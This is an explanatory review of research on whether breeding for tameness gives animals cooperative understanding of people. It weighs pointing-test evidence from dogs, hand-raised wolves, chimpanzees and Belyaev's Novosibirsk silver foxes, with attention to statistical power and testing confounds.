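# Does Selection for Friendliness Produce Cooperative Understanding? The Evidence from Dogs, Tame Foxes and Wolves

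## What does the pointing test measure, and how do dogs do on it?

Whether animals bred for friendliness also come to understand people is an open question. Most of the evidence comes from dogs, wolves, and farm foxes in Novosibirsk, Siberia, that geneticists have bred for tameness over many generations. Much of it comes from one kind of test, in which a person points at one of two containers and the animal picks one. What we can conclude from the results depends on what, if anything, an animal has to understand to pass.

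Domestication is evolution in which people decide, deliberately or not, which animals breed. It can only work on differences that parents pass on to their offspring. Geneticists predict its effect with the formula R = h²S. S is how far the chosen parents stand above their population's average on some trait, h² (the heritability) is the share of the variation in that trait that comes from inherited differences, and R is how far the offspring stand above the old average. If breeders choose animals that score 10 points above average for tameness and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should score about 3 points higher. Selection on one trait can also change a second trait when the same genes affect both, so breeders who only ever chose calm animals might also have ended up with socially skilled ones.

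### The object-choice task

The usual test is the object-choice task. McCreary, Jones and Kuhlmeier (2023), in *Following the human point*, counted 126 papers from 1991 to 2021 on animals following human pointing. The details differ between laboratories, but a typical session runs like this:

1. In a few warm-up trials the animal watches food go into a container, so that it learns that containers can hold food.
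2. The experimenter puts food in one of two containers behind a screen.
3. The experimenter removes the screen and signals the right container by pointing at it, looking at it, tapping it or placing a marker on it.
4. A handler releases the animal, which may choose once. If it picks the right container it eats the food, and otherwise it gets nothing.
5. Over the following trials the food changes sides in an irregular order.

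Dogs could find the food by smell, so experimenters often rub both containers with food or tape a treat inside each. They also run trials in which nobody gives a signal, because a dog that was following its nose would still succeed on those. To check for learning during the test, they look at the first trial or compare early trials with late ones. Kaminski and Nitzschner (2013) review this work in *Do dogs get the point?* and report that dogs do no better than chance without a signal, and that several research groups found dogs succeeded from the first trial and did not improve afterwards. A handler who knows where the food is can also steer a dog without meaning to, so careful laboratories blindfold handlers or ask them to shut their eyes.

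With two containers the chance level is 50%, and researchers need a rule for telling skill from lucky guessing. Take an animal that gets 18 trials. A guesser averages 9 correct but will often score 10 or 11. The probability that a guesser gets at least k right is the sum of C(18, i)/2¹⁸ for i from k to 18, which comes to 0.119 for 12 or more and 0.048 for 13 or more. So 13 out of 18 is the lowest score that beats chance at the conventional 5% level. (This is a one-tailed test, which only looks for scores above chance. A two-tailed test would need 14.)

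The rule misses many competent animals. An animal with a 70% chance of choosing correctly on each trial reaches 13 correct choices in only about 53% of sessions, so researchers also compare the group's average with 50%. With enough animals, though, that comparison detects effects too small to matter for any single dog.

### The 2002 experiments

Hare, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *The domestication of social cognition in dogs*, used this task to ask where dogs' skill comes from. McCreary and colleagues think the paper was probably the main reason that research on pointing grew so fast and turned so heavily towards dogs. It set three explanations against each other:

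- **Inheritance from wolves.** Wolves hunt in groups and have to read both their packmates and their prey, so dogs may simply have kept a general skill. If so, wolves should do at least as well as dogs.
- **Exposure to humans.** Dogs may learn the skill from living with people. Then dogs with more human contact should do better, and puppies should do badly.
- **The domestication hypothesis.** The skill arose during domestication and needs little individual experience. Then dogs should beat wolves, and differences in rearing should matter little.

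The first experiment compared 11 dogs with 11 chimpanzees. The experimenter reached towards the right container, looked at it and marked it with a wooden block. Nine dogs beat chance individually, and two chimpanzees did. (If all 11 chimpanzees had been guessing, two or more would still have passed about one time in ten, so the two successes are weak evidence that any of them could do it.)

The second experiment, the main evidence for the argument, compared seven adult dogs with seven human-raised adult wolves. The experimenter used three signals: looking at the bowl while pointing at it and tapping it; looking at the bowl and pointing with the finger 10 to 15 cm away; and pointing at the bowl while looking at the animal. Dogs found more food than wolves with every signal, and the two did not differ without a signal. All seven dogs individually beat chance with tapping, five when the experimenter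 looked and pointed at the bowl, and four when the experimenter pointed while looking at the animal. No wolf beat chance in any condition.

As a group, though, the wolves narrowly beat chance when the experimenter looked and pointed (t = 2.45, about the significance threshold for seven animals). They also beat chance when Hare and colleagues pooled the results for the three signals. So the wolves did worse than the dogs but still made some use of human gestures.

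The third experiment tested whether dogs are just better than wolves at any food game that a human runs. Five dogs and five wolves watched the food being hidden, then had to wait before choosing. Four of the five animals of each species beat chance, and the two species did equally well.

The fourth experiment tested 32 puppies aged 9 to 26 weeks. Some had lived with families, while others had stayed with their littermates in a kennel and saw people for a few minutes a day. As a group, the puppies beat chance whether the experimenter looked and pointed or only looked, though they did much better with the point. Neither age nor rearing made a detectable difference. When the experimenter looked and pointed, three of six family-reared puppies and five of six kennel puppies passed individually.

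Hare and colleagues favored domestication as the explanation because wolves scored poorly, which counted against dogs having inherited the skill from wolves, and kennel puppies scored well, which counted against dogs learning it through exposure to people. They suggested that dogs which used human signals more flexibly had a selective advantage, and proposed the Novosibirsk foxes as a further test. Their argument against exposure is the weaker of the two, because comparisons of six puppies with six others can miss a fairly large effect of rearing, and the kennel puppies still had some experience of people from a few minutes a day with the person who brought their food.

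### What a correct choice shows

On a rich reading, a dog that goes to the right bowl has understood that the human is informing it about the food. Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, explain that the animal has to see that the person wants it to attend to that bowl, and then work out why. Lean readings assume much less understanding. The dog may be drawn to the hand, go wherever an arm moves, have learned that human hands bring food, or treat the point as an order to go somewhere.

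Attraction to the hand or body does not fully explain why dogs follow pointing. Kaminski and Nitzschner describe experiments in which dogs followed a point even though the person stood behind the wrong container or walked away from the right one. Six-week-old puppies succeeded when they had to move away from the hand to reach the target. Learned association is harder to exclude, since pet dogs see hands deliver food every day. But the review also reports that dogs mostly ignored an outstretched arm with a protruding finger when the person was checking a watch and made no eye contact, which learned association does not easily explain.

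Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025), in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*, tested whether any directional movement would do. They trained 20 pet dogs in Vienna to wear goggles with one camera on the eye and another on the scene. The experimenter called the dog's name and then gave one of five treatments, six times each. The dogs chose correctly in:

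- 72% of trials when the experimenter pointed and looked at the bowl
- 64% when she only pointed
- 57% when she only looked
- 50% when she pretended to throw a ball towards it
- 42% when she gave no signal

Dogs chose the correct bowl more often than chance only in the two treatments with pointing. The fake throw drew their eyes towards the correct side about as much as pointing did, but they seldom looked from the hand to the bowl. They did so significantly more often when the experimenter pointed and looked. Dogs that had looked at the correct bowl chose it 72% of the time, compared with 54% for dogs that had not.

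Völter and colleagues take this as evidence that dogs are sensitive to what a point refers to. It does count against the idea that dogs go wherever an arm moves. But the two gestures also differed physically. The pointing hand stayed within 15 to 30 cm of the bowl for three seconds, while the throwing hand went straight back behind the experimenter, so the bowl may just have been the next thing a dog saw after the hand. Pointing without looking also did not guide the dogs' choices significantly better than the fake throw did.

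*ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023) tested the rich reading in a different way, with far more dogs. Young children follow a point when the person first shows that the message is for them, for instance by eye contact or a special tone of voice. If dogs also take pointing as communication, such signals should affect whether they follow it. At 20 sites, experimenters pointed eight times after making eye contact and speaking in a high-pitched voice, and eight times after looking down and clearing their throats. The consortium registered its predictions and analysis in advance. In an earlier pilot in Vienna, 61 dogs had chosen correctly 60% of the time with the attention-getting signals and 53% without them, as predicted.

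It did not hold in the main study. The 455 dogs in the analysis chose correctly 53% of the time with the signals and 52% without, a difference well within chance. They scored 51% in the smell control. Both pointing scores were significantly above 50%, but the effect was tiny, and the large sample made it detectable. A score of 53% means about one more correct choice in 33 trials than guessing would produce.

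ManyDogs Project and colleagues do not conclude from this that dogs cannot follow pointing. They used a hard gesture, a two-second point across the body without looking at the target. Of the 704 dogs that started, 235 did not finish, many of them anxious or unmotivated, and most of the rest tended to choose one side whatever the experimenter did. The researchers also grant that the comparison is weak evidence about communication, because dogs that barely follow a point show almost no effect for eye contact to strengthen.

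Still, the difficulty of the gesture can be only part of the story. Two earlier studies that they cite used a similar point for just one second, with the finger 120 cm from the container, and the dogs scored around 70%. ManyDogs Project and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured positive results, so that the older literature makes dogs look more reliable than they are. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to discount the high scores from small samples somewhat. (The project also tried to estimate how much breeds differ genetically on the task. The estimate came out near zero, but the plausible range with attention-getting signals ran from 0 to 0.49, so it settles nothing.)

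Kaminski and Nitzschner favour the reading that dogs treat a point as an order to go somewhere. They cite a study in which dogs followed a point to the wrong container 79% of the time, although they could sniff both containers first. That result is ambiguous, since a dog might also trust a human informant over its own nose. Better evidence is that dogs ignore a helpful gesture when the person directs it at somebody else. That is what we would expect if they took it as an order, since an order concerns only the one who receives it. The gesture is just as informative to an onlooker, and 14-month-old children make use of it. Völter and colleagues review another experiment that fits this reading, in which a person pointed at one of two toys, the toys swapped places, and the dogs preferred the place the person had pointed at over the toy. Against this reading, they mention dogs that searched an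 empty spot for a long time after someone pointed there, as if they expected to find something.

Dogs may understand that a person who points is telling them something, but the evidence fits at least as well the idea that they attend closely to people and go where people send them. A high score on the pointing test is good evidence that a dog responds to people, but much weaker evidence that it understands them.

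### Did dogs and apes take the same test?

The comparison with chimpanzees is also problematic because researchers have treated dogs and primates differently in almost every respect. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019) found this in *Ontogeny vs. Phylogeny in Primate/Canid Comparisons*, a review of 71 object-choice studies with 2,534 animals.

| | Dogs | Nonhuman primates |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier between animal and experimenter | under 1% | 99% |
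| Close daily contact with people | 91% | 6% |
| Point made across the body | 18% | 74% |
| Finger close to the container | 26% | 84% |
| Median distance between containers | 155 cm | 58 cm |

Clark and colleagues conclude that nobody can attribute the gap between dogs and apes to domestication while these differences remain. Hare and colleagues say they tested their own dogs and chimpanzees the same way, but McCreary and colleagues list that paper among those that used the closer layout for apes and the wider one for dogs. The objection is sound, but it does not show that the apes were at a disadvantage overall. The experimenter held the point until the animal chose for around 90% of the primates and 42% of the dogs, and a point that stays in place should be easier to use.

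Kirchhofer and colleagues came closest to a reply in an earlier study. They asked 32 dogs and 20 chimpanzees to fetch whichever of two visible objects the experimenter pointed at, and put half of the dogs behind a barrier. Out of 16 trials, dogs without a barrier got 12.2 right on average, dogs with one got 10.1, and chimpanzees got 8.2, about what guessing would produce. The barrier reduced the dogs' lead over the chimpanzees by about half. Nine dogs and no chimpanzees individually did better than chance.

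Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, answered with a different task. Their 35 chimpanzees had to put a rock into whichever of two pipes the experimenter pointed at. In the first session of 20 trials, they averaged 66% correct, and 11 of them individually beat chance. This is strong evidence against the idea that chimpanzees can't use pointing at all. But the animals had already practised with one pipe while the experimenter pointed at it, and each correct choice earned a click and food, so their score may partly reflect learning.

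Hopkins and colleagues also object that only 32 of the 73 dogs in the earlier study completed it, which would leave an unusually willing sample. The objection is fair, but the chimpanzees were a select group too, because keepers had picked nine of the 44 at one site for their willingness to fetch.

Later experiments tested dogs under conditions like those used with apes. Clark and Leavens (2019) had dogs choose from inside a child's playpen. In one study the playpen did not affect their use of pointing, but in a second the dogs inside it did not perform above chance. In both studies, the playpen made dogs more likely to make no choice. Clark and Leavens (2021) also varied the distance between the cups, testing 24 dogs. Inside the playpen, the median dog got 88% right with the cups close together and 50% with the cups far apart, mainly because it often made no choice when they were far apart.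 Without the playpen, the distance made no difference. Critics had suggested that nearby cups distract apes from the gesture, but these dogs showed no sign of that. The playpen affected performance, but much of its effect seems to be on whether dogs choose at all.

Dogs and chimpanzees probably do differ on this test, but by less than the 2002 result of nine against two implies. The difference is also poor evidence about domestication, because dogs and chimpanzees differ in so many other ways. Comparing dogs with wolves comes closest to isolating domestication, but the 2002 comparison used seven animals of each kind, and critics have since disputed the conditions in which the wolves were tested.

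## Did breeding foxes for tameness alone make them better at following human gestures?

The Novosibirsk breeders selected foxes only for calmness around people, so their foxes can show what that selection does by itself. Even a large comparison of dogs with wolves could not show which kind of selection made the difference, because nobody recorded how people chose among early dogs. People may have kept the dogs that responded to signals, or just the ones that didn't bite or run away.

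### Belyaev's foxes

Dmitri Belyaev started the experiment in 1959, and Lyudmila Trut led it for decades. As Dugatkin (2018) recounts in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, Belyaev mainly wanted to understand how wolves became dogs, but he worked with silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox. He began with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms.

Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020) report in *Human Social Evolution* that, to select foxes for breeding, an experimenter put a gloved hand into a young fox's cage and watched its reaction. Most of the early foxes were frightened, aggressive or both, but a few explored the hand. The breeders used roughly the tamest 10% of each generation. They did not train the foxes or give them prolonged contact with people, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect inheritance. Hare gave a simpler version in Harvard Magazine's *Best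 Friend Bests Chimp* (2003), in which a researcher stood in front of the cage when the kits were four weeks old, and the kits that came forward were the ones that eventually bred. By that account, the breeders selected for willingness to approach people as well as for lack of fear.

Within about ten generations, the tame-line foxes were seeking out human contact. The institute also kept control foxes. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) describes another line that the institute bred for aggression.

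The foxes help separate two explanations for dogs' skill with human gestures. In *The domestication of social cognition in dogs*, Hare and his co-authors suggested that domestication had selected dogs directly for social-cognitive abilities. The by-product hypothesis is that the skill was a side effect of selection against fear and aggression. Both kinds of selection could have acted on dogs for thousands of years, but nobody in Novosibirsk had bred either fox population for its use of human gestures, or even tested that skill.

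If tame-line foxes follow gestures better than control foxes, selection for tameness may be enough to produce the difference, though this wouldn't rule out that people also selected dogs for communication. If tame-line foxes do no better, that would cast serious doubt on the by-product hypothesis.

### The 2005 experiments

In 2005, Hare, Trut and their colleagues reported four experiments, two of which used the object-choice task. *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* in Scientific American describes the experiments in detail.

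The first compared 11 tame-line kits with 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old. Each animal had three or four play sessions with the experimenter, who waited for it to make contact. Testing began only once the animal took food from the experimenter's hand and from the bowls. In each of 18 trials, the experimenter pointed and looked at the correct bowl, and kept doing so while the animal chose. Foxes and puppies did equally well, both scoring well above chance. Ten of the foxes also had trials without a gesture, in which they could not reliably find the food. Scores did not improve over the 18 trials.

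"Equally well" is imprecise because the groups were so small. With 11 animals per group and 18 trials each, the study would fail to detect a true gap of about 13 percentage points roughly one time in five, even if all the animals within a group were equally skilled.

Another experiment repeated the procedure with control foxes in place of the puppies. The tame-line foxes scored significantly higher, but the control foxes also followed the gesture above chance, again with no sign of learning during the test. Popular accounts tend to omit the control foxes' success. One in Air & Space describes them as failing to follow gestures at all, which makes a difference of degree look like a new skill.

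The remaining two experiments used toys instead of hidden food, with 17 tame-line and 17 control foxes aged three to four months. The experimenter sat behind two flexible metal toys, looked at one, pointed at it and touched it so that it moved and made a small noise. Once the toys were within the fox's reach, the experimenter recorded which one it touched first. Tame-line foxes were more likely than chance to pick the toy that the human had touched, and control foxes were not.

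The other version was the same except that an object seemed to move the toy. Here the two groups did not differ significantly. The control foxes chose the moved toy more often when an object had moved it than when a human had. (They never had to choose between a toy that a human had moved and one that an object had moved. The comparison is between the two tests.)

Hare's team took the second toy test as evidence that tame-line foxes are not just better at any game of this sort. That evidence is a bit weak, because the groups' scores did look different, and a non-significant difference among 34 animals doesn't show that the groups were equal. The control foxes' stronger response to the object is better evidence that their difficulty had something to do with people.

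### Did selection add an ability or remove an obstacle?

Selection for tameness could have given the foxes a new ability. It could also have removed something that stopped them from using an ability they already had, or made them more interested in people.

Control foxes, which were not bred for tameness, could also follow human gestures, though less reliably. This is strong evidence that the selection did not create a new ability. The by-product hypothesis doesn't require one either. Hare's team wrote that animals that no longer felt fear or disinterest could apply their existing problem-solving skills to humans. Their paper's title refers to "social cognitive evolution", which suggests a larger change. A commentary in the same issue of the journal, *Animal Evolution* (2005), made the more modest claim that the tame foxes had "some of" dogs' abilities.

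The toy tests suggest that the control foxes faced an obstacle. In both tests a toy moved and made a noise, but a human set it off in one and an object in the other. If the control foxes had been indifferent to people, the movement should have attracted them about equally in both tests. Instead it attracted them less when a human caused it, as we would expect if they were wary of the person. They may also have been distracted from the toys by watching the human, but that would be an obstacle too.

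Selection clearly also made the foxes more interested in people. Tame-line foxes sniff and lick their caretakers and wag their tails when excited. It's less clear whether this interest raised their scores. In the 2005 tests, they were no more likely than control foxes to approach an unfamiliar person or object, but when they did approach, they were much faster. Either less fear or more interest could explain this result about equally well.

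If interest did raise the scores, the foxes may have chosen the correct bowl because they were drawn to the experimenter's hand, not because they understood the pointing. The breeders had favoured kits that came towards people, and every animal had taken food from the experimenter's hand before the test. A fox that likes hands, or expects food from them, will tend to go to the bowl on the side of the outstretched hand. Trials without a gesture can't rule this out, because they had no outstretched hand to approach. Researchers have separated the two possibilities in dogs by having the person stand behind the wrong container while pointing at the right one. The fox experiments had no such condition, so the object-choice task may partly have measured the trait that Belyaev selected for.

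Learning may also have contributed to the tame foxes' performance. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs?*, argue that domestication is neither necessary nor sufficient for following human gestures. They propose that an animal must accept humans as companions early in life and then learn that following the actions of human limbs brings rewards. Tame-line foxes would presumably accept humans sooner, and so learn more from the same few hours of contact. The flat scores over 18 trials don't count against this, because the foxes could have learned during the play sessions or at feeding time.

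This explanation is compatible with the by-product hypothesis if the by-product is a greater readiness to learn from people. It also fits evidence from some undomesticated species. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reviews studies in which dolphins and seals seem to understand that human cues are communicative, and notes that these animals typically had years of intensive contact with people.

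### How far can we trust the comparison?

The biggest statistical problem is that the experiment compared one tame line with one control population, and testing more foxes would not fix this. Small closed populations drift apart by chance, including in traits that nobody selects for. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, point out that both populations are small enough for chance alone to explain even large differences in how common a gene variant is. Chance is a poor explanation for the tameness, which changed in the direction the breeders selected for. It is a more serious concern for the difference in gesture use, which was not selected for.

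One remedy would be to check whether tamer foxes within a population follow gestures better. Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, objected that nobody had shown such a link between an individual animal's fear or aggression and its score. Another would be to test the line bred for aggression. If fear and aggression hold foxes back, those foxes should do worse than the controls, provided they can be tested at all.

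By the time of the pointing test, the control foxes had also had more human contact than typical farm foxes. They had been through the same play sessions as the tame-line foxes, and Gácsi and colleagues describe both the selected and unselected cubs as socialized. This extra handling can't explain why the tame-line foxes did better. If anything, it probably narrowed the gap by making the controls less afraid. But we can infer little from the controls' above-chance score about foxes without such experience.

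Nobody seems to have published a replication of the pointing result in more than twenty years, so the evidence for it still comes from one team. In a more recent study at the Novosibirsk institute of how foxes make decisions while they learn, Mukhamedshina and Kharlamova (2024) compared tame, aggressive and unselected animals. The tame foxes were less afraid of new objects and explored them with more varied movements. This makes it more plausible that part of the tame-line foxes' advantage in the 2005 study came from being at ease in a strange situation, and had little to do with humans in particular.

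The nearest thing to a replication in another species is a ferret study, *Man's Underground Best Friend*. Domestic ferrets reliably followed human directional gestures, while wild hybrids did not, despite intensive socialization. This supports a link between domestication and the use of gestures, but it doesn't favour the by-product hypothesis over direct selection, because people have long used ferrets for hunting and may well have bred the responsive ones.

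### Does it matter that the foxes came from fur farms?

Lord and colleagues trace Belyaev's foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the late 1800s. Popular accounts instead say he turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. Experts at the time of the Canadian farms linked docility to better breeding, and a 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one of the foxes in his arms. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian fur industry, and Belyaev later preferentially picked exceptionally calm foxes from their descendants.

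Lord and colleagues mainly use this history to challenge the idea of a domestication syndrome, a set of traits such as floppy ears and white patches that supposedly follows from selection for tameness. Foxes on the Canadian farms already had several of these traits. *Straw Foxes* (Zeder, 2020) defended the syndrome in reply. According to Gleeson and Wilson's summary, Zeder argued that finding signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes can't show that it doesn't exist. Other critics objected that Lord's team had defined the syndrome too narrowly.

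Most of this dispute doesn't affect the gesture experiments. The tame-line and control foxes both came from farm stock, so their shared history can't explain why they differ. Lord's team also accepts that the selected foxes show inherited differences in social development, including in when cubs most easily form social bonds.

The foxes' fur-farm history, however, weakens the argument about a new ability. Control foxes follow pointing, so the skill did not require Belyaev's selection, but wild foxes may still lack it, because generations of breeding on fur farms could already have made the ancestors of both groups more responsive to people. That earlier breeding also explains how behaviour could change so fast, since the breeders were concentrating variation that already existed. Belyaev had much less success with wild river otters, few of which bred in captivity, and the project ended. Early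 dogs may therefore have changed more slowly than the foxes did, even if they underwent the same kind of selection.

### Fear or self-control?

Gácsi and colleagues doubt that reduced fear and aggression fully explain why dogs cooperate with people. They propose that domestication also improved dogs' ability to hold back an action, so they can wait and look at a person's face when there is food around. They add that fox cubs can follow a simple pointing gesture whether or not they come from the line bred for tameness, and take this as a sign that tameness doesn't matter for such gestures. Both groups of foxes did beat chance, but Gácsi and colleagues leave out that the tame-line foxes scored higher.

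People often confuse calmness with self-control. A calm fox has little urge to flee or bite, whereas a self-controlled fox has the urge but resists it. Hare told Air & Space that the dog's story "starts with emotional restraint", which could mean either. In the object-choice task, the two foxes would look much the same, because both would stay put, watch the human and then choose.

The fox evidence gives the self-control proposal little support so far. Belyaev's procedure favoured a friendly reaction to a hand, which doesn't obviously require restraint. Mukhamedshina and Kharlamova also tested what foxes did when they were no longer rewarded for gazing at a food source, as they had learned to do. The tame foxes tried more different actions than the other groups, which doesn't look much like restraint, although the test wasn't designed to measure self-control. Shilton and colleagues make a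 stronger case for selection on emotional control, but their argument is about human evolution, and they contrast humans with domesticated animals. A more direct test would have the foxes wait for a larger piece of food with no human in sight. If selection only reduced their fear of people, the tame-line foxes should have no particular advantage in this test.

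## Is the difference between dogs and wolves bred or learned?

Dogs seem to inherit an advantage in dealing with people, though wolves raised among people can make up much of the gap by adulthood. Most researchers on both sides of the dispute now accept roughly this, but they disagree about whether the advantage is a skill at following human gestures or something simpler, such as a habit of looking at faces or a lack of fear of strangers.

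### Why researchers hand-raise the wolves

A wolf that grows up with its mother is usually afraid of people, so it would do badly on the object-choice task whatever it was able to understand. Udell and colleagues explain that young wolves form social bonds during a period that starts earlier and is shorter than in dogs. In dogs, the period lasts from about three weeks of age until at least 12 weeks. To get a wolf used to people, keepers have to take it from its mother at 10 to 14 days and stay with it around the clock until it is three or four months old. If they start after 21 days, they are much less likely to succeed.

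If hand-raised wolves do worse than dogs that have had no more human contact, upbringing is a poor explanation for the gap. It could still contribute, because the same upbringing can affect the two species differently. An eight-week-old wolf may be further through its bonding period than an eight-week-old dog. Udell and colleagues think many comparisons, including the one between tame-line and control foxes, matched animals by age when they should have considered their stage of development.

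### The Budapest wolves

Ethologists in Budapest raised wolf pups individually in family homes from the age of four days. In *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference*, Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues (2003) gave four of them the object-choice task over seven months, starting at four months old. All four wolves chose correctly when the experimenter touched the right container, and two did when she pointed from 5 to 10 cm away. At first, none followed a brief point from about 50 cm, but one improved and got 80% right by the end.

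Miklósi and colleagues thought the wolves could have followed the easier signals just by learning that hands bring food. To follow the distant pointing gesture, an animal also has to look up at the person's upper body, and the researchers suspected that wolves rarely did.

In one experiment, nine wolves and nine dogs learned to get meat by opening a bin and by pulling a rope out of a cage. The two species learned equally fast. The experimenters then jammed the bin, tied down the rope and watched each animal for two minutes. In the rope test, seven of nine dogs looked back at the person, compared with two of seven wolves. In the bin test, five of seven dogs and two of seven wolves did. The dogs looked back sooner and for longer in both tests, though the difference in duration in the bin test was not quite significant (p = 0.056).

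Miklósi and colleagues concluded that dogs have an inherited tendency to look at people. Wolves may instead look at people less because they are more persistent, and an animal still pulling at a rope has little reason to look up. The equal learning speeds don't rule this out, because they measure how fast the animals succeeded, not how long they would keep trying after failing. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing*, published in 2024, accepts that persistence might explain results from unsolvable tasks, but reports that dogs have consistently gazed at people more than wolves of the same age, even when researchers raised both the same way.

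Gácsi and colleagues, from the same group, then compared dogs and hand-raised wolves at three ages:

| Age | Animals analysed | Gesture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 9 wolves, 7 dogs | Brief point, finger about 30 cm from the container | Wolves 66% correct, dogs 61% |
| 4 months | 7 wolves, 7 dogs | Distal momentary pointing | Wolves at chance, dogs above it |
| Adult | 8 wolves, 8 dogs | Distal momentary pointing | Both above chance, no significant difference |

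The eight-week result makes the wolves look better than they were. Only six of the 13 pups completed the first session. Most of the others either would not stay at the starting point or went to the wrong container after watching the food go into the right one. Four still could not be tested a week later. The pups that remained were presumably the calmer and more attentive ones, so their scores are weak evidence about wolf pups in general.

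The four-month result is the best evidence here for a real difference, but it is barely significant (p = 0.049). The adult result shows that wolves can follow distal momentary pointing. It doesn't show that they are as good at it as dogs, because comparing eight wolves with eight dogs over 20 trials would probably miss a true gap of ten percentage points. These wolves also had a lot of practice with people, since they were four and a half years old on average and sometimes took part in public shows and film shoots.

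At every age, the wolves struggled more with their handlers than the dogs did and took longer to make eye contact with the experimenter. The pointing test involved no puzzle, so persistence at solving one can't fully explain why wolves look at people less.

Gácsi and colleagues explain the pattern with a "synergistic" hypothesis, in which breeding and learning reinforce each other. On this view, domestication gave dogs self-control and also reduced the amount of contact they need before they treat people as social partners. Puppies therefore look at people early and often, and by looking they learn what gestures predict, which gives them more reason to look. Wolves can learn the same things, but they start later and need much more contact.

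The idea that breeding and learning both contribute seems largely plausible, but it is hard to test because it doesn't specify how much each contributes. The most direct support comes from seven adult wolves, among which those that made eye contact sooner also scored higher (r = −0.86). No other group showed this correlation.

In *Effects of selection for cooperation and attention in dogs* (2009), Gácsi, McGreevy and colleagues compared how well different groups of dogs used human pointing. They tested 30 dogs from breeds that work in constant view of a person, 30 from breeds that work out of sight, and 30 mongrels. They concluded that selection for visual cooperation may have improved dogs' use of pointing. This is only modest evidence for an effect of breeding, because owners may also raise and train these breeds differently.

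### Can wolves outperform dogs?

In *Wolves outperform dogs in following human social cues* (2008), Monique Udell, Nicole Dorey and Clive Wynne challenged the idea that dogs follow human cues better than wolves do. They pointed out that Hare's team had tested its wolves and dogs under different conditions in 2002. In their own tests, as summarised in Faunalytics' *What Separates Dogs from Wolves?*, well-socialised wolves did better than chance outdoors, as pet dogs did indoors. Most pet dogs failed outdoors, most shelter dogs failed indoors, and pet dogs tested behind a fence also failed.

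This is good evidence that the setting can hide an animal's skill, which weakens the 2002 comparison. The evidence that wolves are better than dogs is much weaker. Each animal had only ten trials, and a dog that is right 70% of the time will get eight or more right in just 38% of sessions, so most dogs could "fail" even if all of them had some skill. Captive wolves also live outdoors, where pet dogs may be more distracted.

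Gácsi and colleagues also objected that the pointing hand was still visible when the animals chose, which makes the task easier, and that the wolves had been through clicker training, in which a click signals that the animal has earned food. Both objections seem right, but they matter less because the adult wolves in Budapest succeeded with the hand withdrawn and without any pretraining. So Udell's team was right that wolves can follow this kind of pointing.

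These results support Udell and colleagues' two-stage hypothesis, which proposes that animals first accept humans as companions and then learn to follow the movements of human limbs. The first stage has to happen during the early bonding period, but the second can happen at any age. On this account, domestication matters mainly because it lengthened the bonding period, so an ordinary puppy comes to accept humans without anyone making a special effort.

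The hypothesis fits evidence from both wild and domestic animals. Some undomesticated animals, including fruit bats and African elephants, have followed human signals after early contact with people. Puppies that grow up without people may later react to them with extreme fear.

These facts show that experience matters, which few researchers deny. A 2008 study of puppies aged six to 24 weeks may come closest to denying it, since it found no improvement with age and concluded that exposure to humans had no major effect. Dorey, Udell and Wynne later reported that puppies did improve between nine and 21 weeks. Hare's group defended its position in *The domestication hypothesis for dogs' skills with human communication* (Hare, Rosati and colleagues, 2010). In a moderate version of that position, given by Wobber and Hare (2009), dog puppies can use basic gestures without extensive exposure to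 people, wolf pups need that exposure, and training can improve dogs further.

Stated this way, the two hypotheses are fairly close. They differ mainly on whether puppies have to learn what a pointing hand means. Researchers can test this by comparing young puppies that have had little human contact with wolves that have had a lot.

### Puppies with less human contact than the wolves

In a 2021 study, Hannah Salomons, Brian Hare and their colleagues compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies. People cared for the wolves for 12 or 24 hours a day, starting when the puppies were 10 or 11 days old. The dogs stayed with their mothers for about six weeks and with their littermates for about eight, and mostly met people during routine care. They then moved in with families.

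The dogs chose correctly in about 78% of pointing trials and the wolves in about 62%. The two species did equally well on tests of memory and inhibition, so the wolves were not worse at tests in general. The inhibition result also counts somewhat against the Budapest group's suggestion that dogs have better inhibition.

The largest difference was in how the puppies treated strangers. The dogs' odds of touching one were about 30 times the wolves'. Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, if a wolf had a 10% chance of touching the stranger, a dog would have about a 77% chance. Wynne, who rejects the claim about gestures, told Science News for Students that the dogs' greater readiness to approach people was "by far the clearest result in the paper".

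Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022), in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*, reanalysed the data. They separated the 18 older dogs in the pointing test, which had already moved in with families, from the 13 younger ones, which still lived with their litters. The older dogs did significantly better than the wolves (b = 1.05, p = 0.005), but the younger ones did not (b = 0.42, standard error 0.338, p = 0.42). Hansen Wheat and colleagues concluded that dogs outperform wolves only after moving into human homes.

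The non-significant difference between the young dogs and the wolves doesn't show that they performed equally well. The estimate b is a difference in log-odds, and 0.42 means that the young dogs' odds of choosing correctly were about 1.5 times the wolves'. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.338, or −0.24 to 1.08. If wolves choose correctly 62% of the time, the interval covers true scores for the young dogs from about 56% to 83%. With only thirteen puppies and six trials each, we can't tell whether the young dogs were slightly worse than the wolves or as far ahead of them as the older dogs were.

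To show that moving into a home made the difference, Hansen Wheat and colleagues would also have to show that the older dogs did better than the younger ones. Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups in *Response to Hansen Wheat et al* and found no significant difference on the pointing task (p = 0.11). In a second task, where the experimenter marked the right bowl with a block, the younger dogs did better than the older ones.

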